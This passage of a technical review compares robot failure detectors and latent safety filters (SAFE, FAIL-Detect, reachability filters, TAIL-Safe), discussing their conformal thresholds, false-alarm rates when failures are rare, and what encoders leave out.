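| Average | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.9 |

Both versions of SAFE did clearly better than chance, so the features contain information about failure that carries over between tasks. SAFE's advantage over the simpler method comes mostly from the SIMPLER benchmark, where each split held out only one task per robot. On the three LIBERO comparisons alone, SAFE leads by about one point on average.

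These scores use the highest value reached by the end of each run, so they do not measure warning time. The running total can only grow, so longer runs would score higher whatever the robot did. If failed runs lasted longer, part of the separation could come from their length. The LSTM's score is not a running total, and it did about as well.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, avoid the need to collect failed runs. Their method, FAIL-Detect, learns what successful demonstrations look like and treats departures from them as signs of failure. Its most consistent score comes from a network that learns to turn observations into random noise. The observations consist of the robot's joint readings and image features from an encoder trained with the policy. For a new observation O, the network f produces

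Z = O + f(O, 0)

and the score is ‖Z‖², the sum of the squared numbers in Z. Familiar observations should give small values typical of the noise, while unfamiliar ones tend to give larger values. Computing the score took at most 0.04 seconds per step in two tests. An earlier method, which compares 256 sampled action plans at every step, took 1.45 seconds.

### Setting the alarm threshold

SAFE and FAIL-Detect both use conformal prediction to set the score that triggers an alarm. The procedure requires successful runs not used to train the detector. It averages the scores of some of these runs at each moment, then measures how far each remaining run deviates from that average. The threshold at each moment is the average plus a margin large enough to keep a chosen share of the remaining runs, usually 95%, below the threshold.

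If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, its largest deviation is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. If the margin is set at the largest deviation in 19 calibration runs, the new run therefore has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of raising a false alarm, however many steps it has. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would require 999 successful calibration runs.

The guarantee does not limit missed failures. A detector with random scores would also raise false alarms in about 5% of successful runs, but it would miss about 95% of failures. Only tests on failed runs can show how many failures a detector misses.

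Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged as failures. It averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on physical robots when using the best detection score for each setting. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an engineer would have to choose a score before seeing the test results. Some robot tests also had very few failures. One towel-folding test had two in 20 runs, so detecting or missing one failure changed balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points.

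The threshold worked less well when conditions changed on the physical robots. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and added a spatula to the table in one task, and changed the towel's colour in another. With the original thresholds, most detectors did worse, and some raised an alarm in nearly every successful run. The successful runs were often slower or jerkier than before, so the alarms reflected a real change. Recalibrating helped but required successful runs in the new conditions. SAFE sets its thresholds on familiar tasks, so the guarantee does not strictly extend to the unseen tasks it is meant to monitor.

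Some alarms also came late. FAIL-Detect usually raised alarms before a normal run would have ended, which is useful for stopping a stuck robot. But in one example the alarm came as a part slipped out of the gripper, and in another it came as two arms dropped a hammer, which would be too late to warn a person standing underneath.

### When failures are rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the policy rarely fails. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the detector catches, and f the share of successful runs with a false alarm. The share of alarms that are correct is then

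p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and gives false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The first three failure rates in the table come from policies that Xu and colleagues tested in simulation, and the last is hypothetical.

| Task | Failures per 10,000 runs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling a frame after a camera bump | 4,700 | 4,230 | 265 | 94% |
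| Putting a square nut on a rod | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| Moving a can | 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs | 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8% for half its alarms on the can task to be correct. If a detector caught 76% of failures and raised no alarm on 76% of successes, which roughly matches FAIL-Detect's average balanced accuracy, only 6% of its alarms on that task would be correct.

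ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy don't show this effect because they don't depend on how common failures are. SAFE's physical test used 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each task, which is sensible for comparing detectors, but a reliable robot fails far less often. If each alarm stops a hospital delivery and calls a nurse, a detector that scores well in such a test could interrupt hundreds of normal deliveries for every real failure it catches.

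### Predicting when failure becomes unavoidable

A monitor that recognises a spill after it has happened cannot prevent it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) estimate whether any action can still prevent a failure. Their method uses a world model, a network that encodes the current images and predicts how the representation will change after each possible action. A classifier ℓ(z) is negative if the representation z shows a failure that has already happened. The value of a state is then

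V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next representation. If every available action leads to a failure, V is negative even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Before each action, the filter checks the value of the predicted next state. If it falls below a small margin, a second policy, trained to keep the value high, takes over.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car with one obstacle, where they could calculate the correct answer. They compared a filter that used camera images and the car's heading with one that used the exact state. The percentages below follow from their results.

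| Input to the filter | Safe states wrongly flagged | Unsafe states missed | Starts from which the car stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | 1.0% | 5.0% | 246 of 250 |
| Images and heading | 2.7% | 1.4% | 240 of 250 |

The image-based filter missed fewer unsafe states but raised more false alarms. The world model had learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving, which covered this small environment well. When the researchers removed right turns from the training data, the filter flagged states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

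In a simulated task where an arm had to lift a block from between two others, the filter reduced runs with a toppled block from 18 to 10 out of 50. In one example, it flagged the state as unsafe at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, whereas the failure classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen. Even at step 14, it was too late to stop the blocks from falling.

The most relevant test for imitation used a physical robot arm and an open bag of sweets. The researchers trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. Without the seal, the same movement tipped the sweets out, so a policy could copy the expert's actions well and still be unsafe.

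The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which fits a drop from 11 to 4 of 15 runs. In all but one of the remaining spills, less than 5% of the contents fell out, whereas the unfiltered policy often spilled about 85%. With a better policy, only one sweet fell out across 15 runs, with or without the filter, so the filter did not noticeably interfere.

The researchers trained it on 1,300 recordings, including 150 deliberate spills, and labelled the visible failures by hand. Spilled sweets are easy to clean up, but collecting 150 recordings of a robot hitting a person would be unacceptable.

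### Collecting failures in a digital twin

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, collect failures in a photorealistic copy of the robot's workspace. They build this digital twin from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes, using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. They then run the trained policy inside it while moving and rotating objects or disturbing the policy with noise. Each task had about 500 runs, of which about 40% failed.

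The monitor combines three scores:

- visibility, which measures whether the target object is in the camera's view;
- recognisability, which measures how close the policy's image features are to those from the demonstrations;
- graspability, which measures how well the gripper lines up with a good grasp.

A small network adjusts the weight of each score during the task. Low visibility is a bad sign while the arm approaches an object, but it is normal when the gripper closes, because the gripper always blocks part of the view. With fixed equal weights, the monitor classified all 152 successful runs in one test as unsafe.

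The combined score h describes the present moment. To predict the outcome, Ahmed and Begum train a value function Q(s, a) on targets that they calculate backwards from the end of each run:

y_t = min(h_t, γ · y_{t+1})

The final target is +1 for success and −1 for failure. With γ at 0.99, the target ten steps before a failure is at most −0.90. A negative Q therefore indicates that this policy is likely to fail if it continues, whereas a negative V in Nakamura and colleagues' filter means no action can prevent failure.

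When Q is negative, the program changes the proposed action a in the direction that raises Q fastest:

a ← a + 0.05 · ∇Q / ‖∇Q‖

It repeats this up to ten times and stops the robot if Q remains negative. The slope of Q has to point towards safety even in bad states, so training also makes Q highest at the actions from successful runs and lower the further an action is from them. With this training, the recovery rate from 200 unsafe simulated states was 100%, compared with 35% for a version that only limited how sharply Q could change.

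The main tests used a Franka robot arm and a simulated version of it. Objects started up to 5 cm and 30° away from their positions in the demonstrations.

| Task | Runs per condition | Success without TAIL-Safe | Success with TAIL-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a sweet, simulation | 200 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Moving an object to a bowl, simulation | 200 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Picking a sweet, physical robot | 50 | 25.0% | 100% |
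| Moving an object to a bowl, physical robot | 50 | 20.0% | 100% |

The improvement is far too large to be due to chance. Still, 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Some of the reported percentages can't be exact, since 25.0% of 50 runs would be 12.5 successes.

On held-out data, the monitor wrongly classified 0.84% of cases as safe and 1.58% as unsafe. In another test, on 152 successful and 118 failed runs, accuracy was 99.3%. The training set for the network that combines the scores had exactly the same counts, so the 99.3% may be accuracy on training data.

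The warning time is also unclear, because the main text gives an average of 410 milliseconds and the appendix gives 23 milliseconds. The robot chooses a new action every 50 milliseconds, so the longer warning would leave about eight control steps for corrections, while the shorter one might leave none.

Ahmed and Begum found that 8% of physical grasp failures looked like successes in the twin, which does not reproduce contact forces accurately. Predictions also become unreliable when objects move further than they did in the training runs. In the conference proceedings abstract, Ahmed and Begum write that the policy is "guaranteed to succeed" from the safe set, but in the full paper they claim only empirical assurance.

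### Information missing from the representation

All these monitors depend on an encoder, so aliasing can affect them as well as policies. If the delivery robot's encoder merges the ledge with the hallway, a monitor with a low threshold will stop the robot in both places, and one with a high threshold will let it keep driving in both. Calibrating the threshold here can reduce either false alarms or missed failures, but not both.

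*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) identifies the same problem in safety filters, which generally assume that the representation contains the features that determine whether a state is safe. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution to their equation would protect the robot only "in its representation of the world".

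*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three encoders. The first belonged to a world model trained without safety labels, and the second to a world model trained jointly with the labels. The third was a separate convolutional encoder trained only on the safety labels, with an output of just 20 numbers. Almost every safe transition shared a region with a hazard in the first two encoders' representations, compared with fewer than half in the third's.

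The researchers then calibrated a filter on each encoder to miss the same share of hazards. In the main comparison, the filter on the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. Because the calibration fixed the share of missed hazards, filters whose encoders lacked information refused more safe actions. At the most permissive setting mentioned, where each filter missed about 20% of hazards, all three did equally well. Adding the safety labels to joint training preserved little extra information, so a safety objective on a shared encoder may not be enough.

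SAFE's results show that the problem is not universal. The VLAs had learned to predict actions, yet their features helped a detector identify failures on tasks it had never encountered. A monitor might also use information that the policy keeps but ignores, such as the instructions that π0 seemed to retain but not follow in the two-bag experiment.

But a detector can also fail to use information that the encoder has kept. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes depended mostly on whether the gripper was open or closed, although the observations included image features. A monitor like this could detect an empty gripper but miss that the robot is holding the wrong bottle. Shortcut learning in VLAs can cause a robot to pick up the wrong object, but the failures that *SAFE* illustrates are mainly missed grasps, slips, imprecise insertions and frozen or unstable movements.

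### Monitors with a separate encoder

Several trained copies of a policy can make the same mistakes, so they are not necessarily an independent check on one another. Ahmed and Begum trained five policies from different starting weights and used disagreement between their actions to detect failures. This detector scored 0.525 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, because the policies tended to choose the same wrong action. They probably shared weaknesses because they had learned from the same demonstrations.

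TAIL-Safe is partly independent of the policy. Its recognisability score and the input to Q use the policy's own image features, but its visibility and graspability scores use depth measurements and a separate model that outlines objects. If the policy's encoder fails to represent the target, those two scores can still reveal a problem. They provide less protection against a hazard that leaves the target visible and easy to grasp, such as a hot pan beside it.

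Nakamura and colleagues' filter for the bag of sweets is more independent of the policy, because its world model uses its own DINOv2 encoder and learned from recordings that included spills. The same filter worked with both diffusion policies and with a person controlling the arm remotely. This supports using a separate encoder, though they did not compare the filter with one that used the policy's features. The filter also relied on the same kinds of camera images as the policy, and these images cannot show exactly where the sweets are inside the bag.

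A separate world model can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations, for example by predicting a safe outcome for a movement it has never encountered. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a filter that takes over when the predicted state has a low safety value, and also when the model's uncertainty about the next state, measured by disagreement between predictions, exceeds a threshold. The uncertainty check helps only if unfamiliar movements produce disagreement, which did not happen reliably with the five policies that Ahmed and Begum compared.

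Engineers may also need to specify a new hazard after training. *AnySafe* (2025) lets them do this with an image, and the filter avoids states whose representations are similar enough to the image's. A calibrated threshold determines how similar they must be. What the filter avoids therefore depends on which states the encoder represents as similar. If the encoder represented full and empty mug shelves almost identically, an image of a full shelf would be of little use, and lowering the similarity threshold would make the robot avoid both.

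Training an encoder on safety labels makes it more likely to keep the relevant details, but only for the labelled hazards. The 20-number encoder had no training signal for anything else, so if its labels covered collisions with furniture but not wet floors, it could discard the shine on wet tiles as easily as the policy's encoder could.
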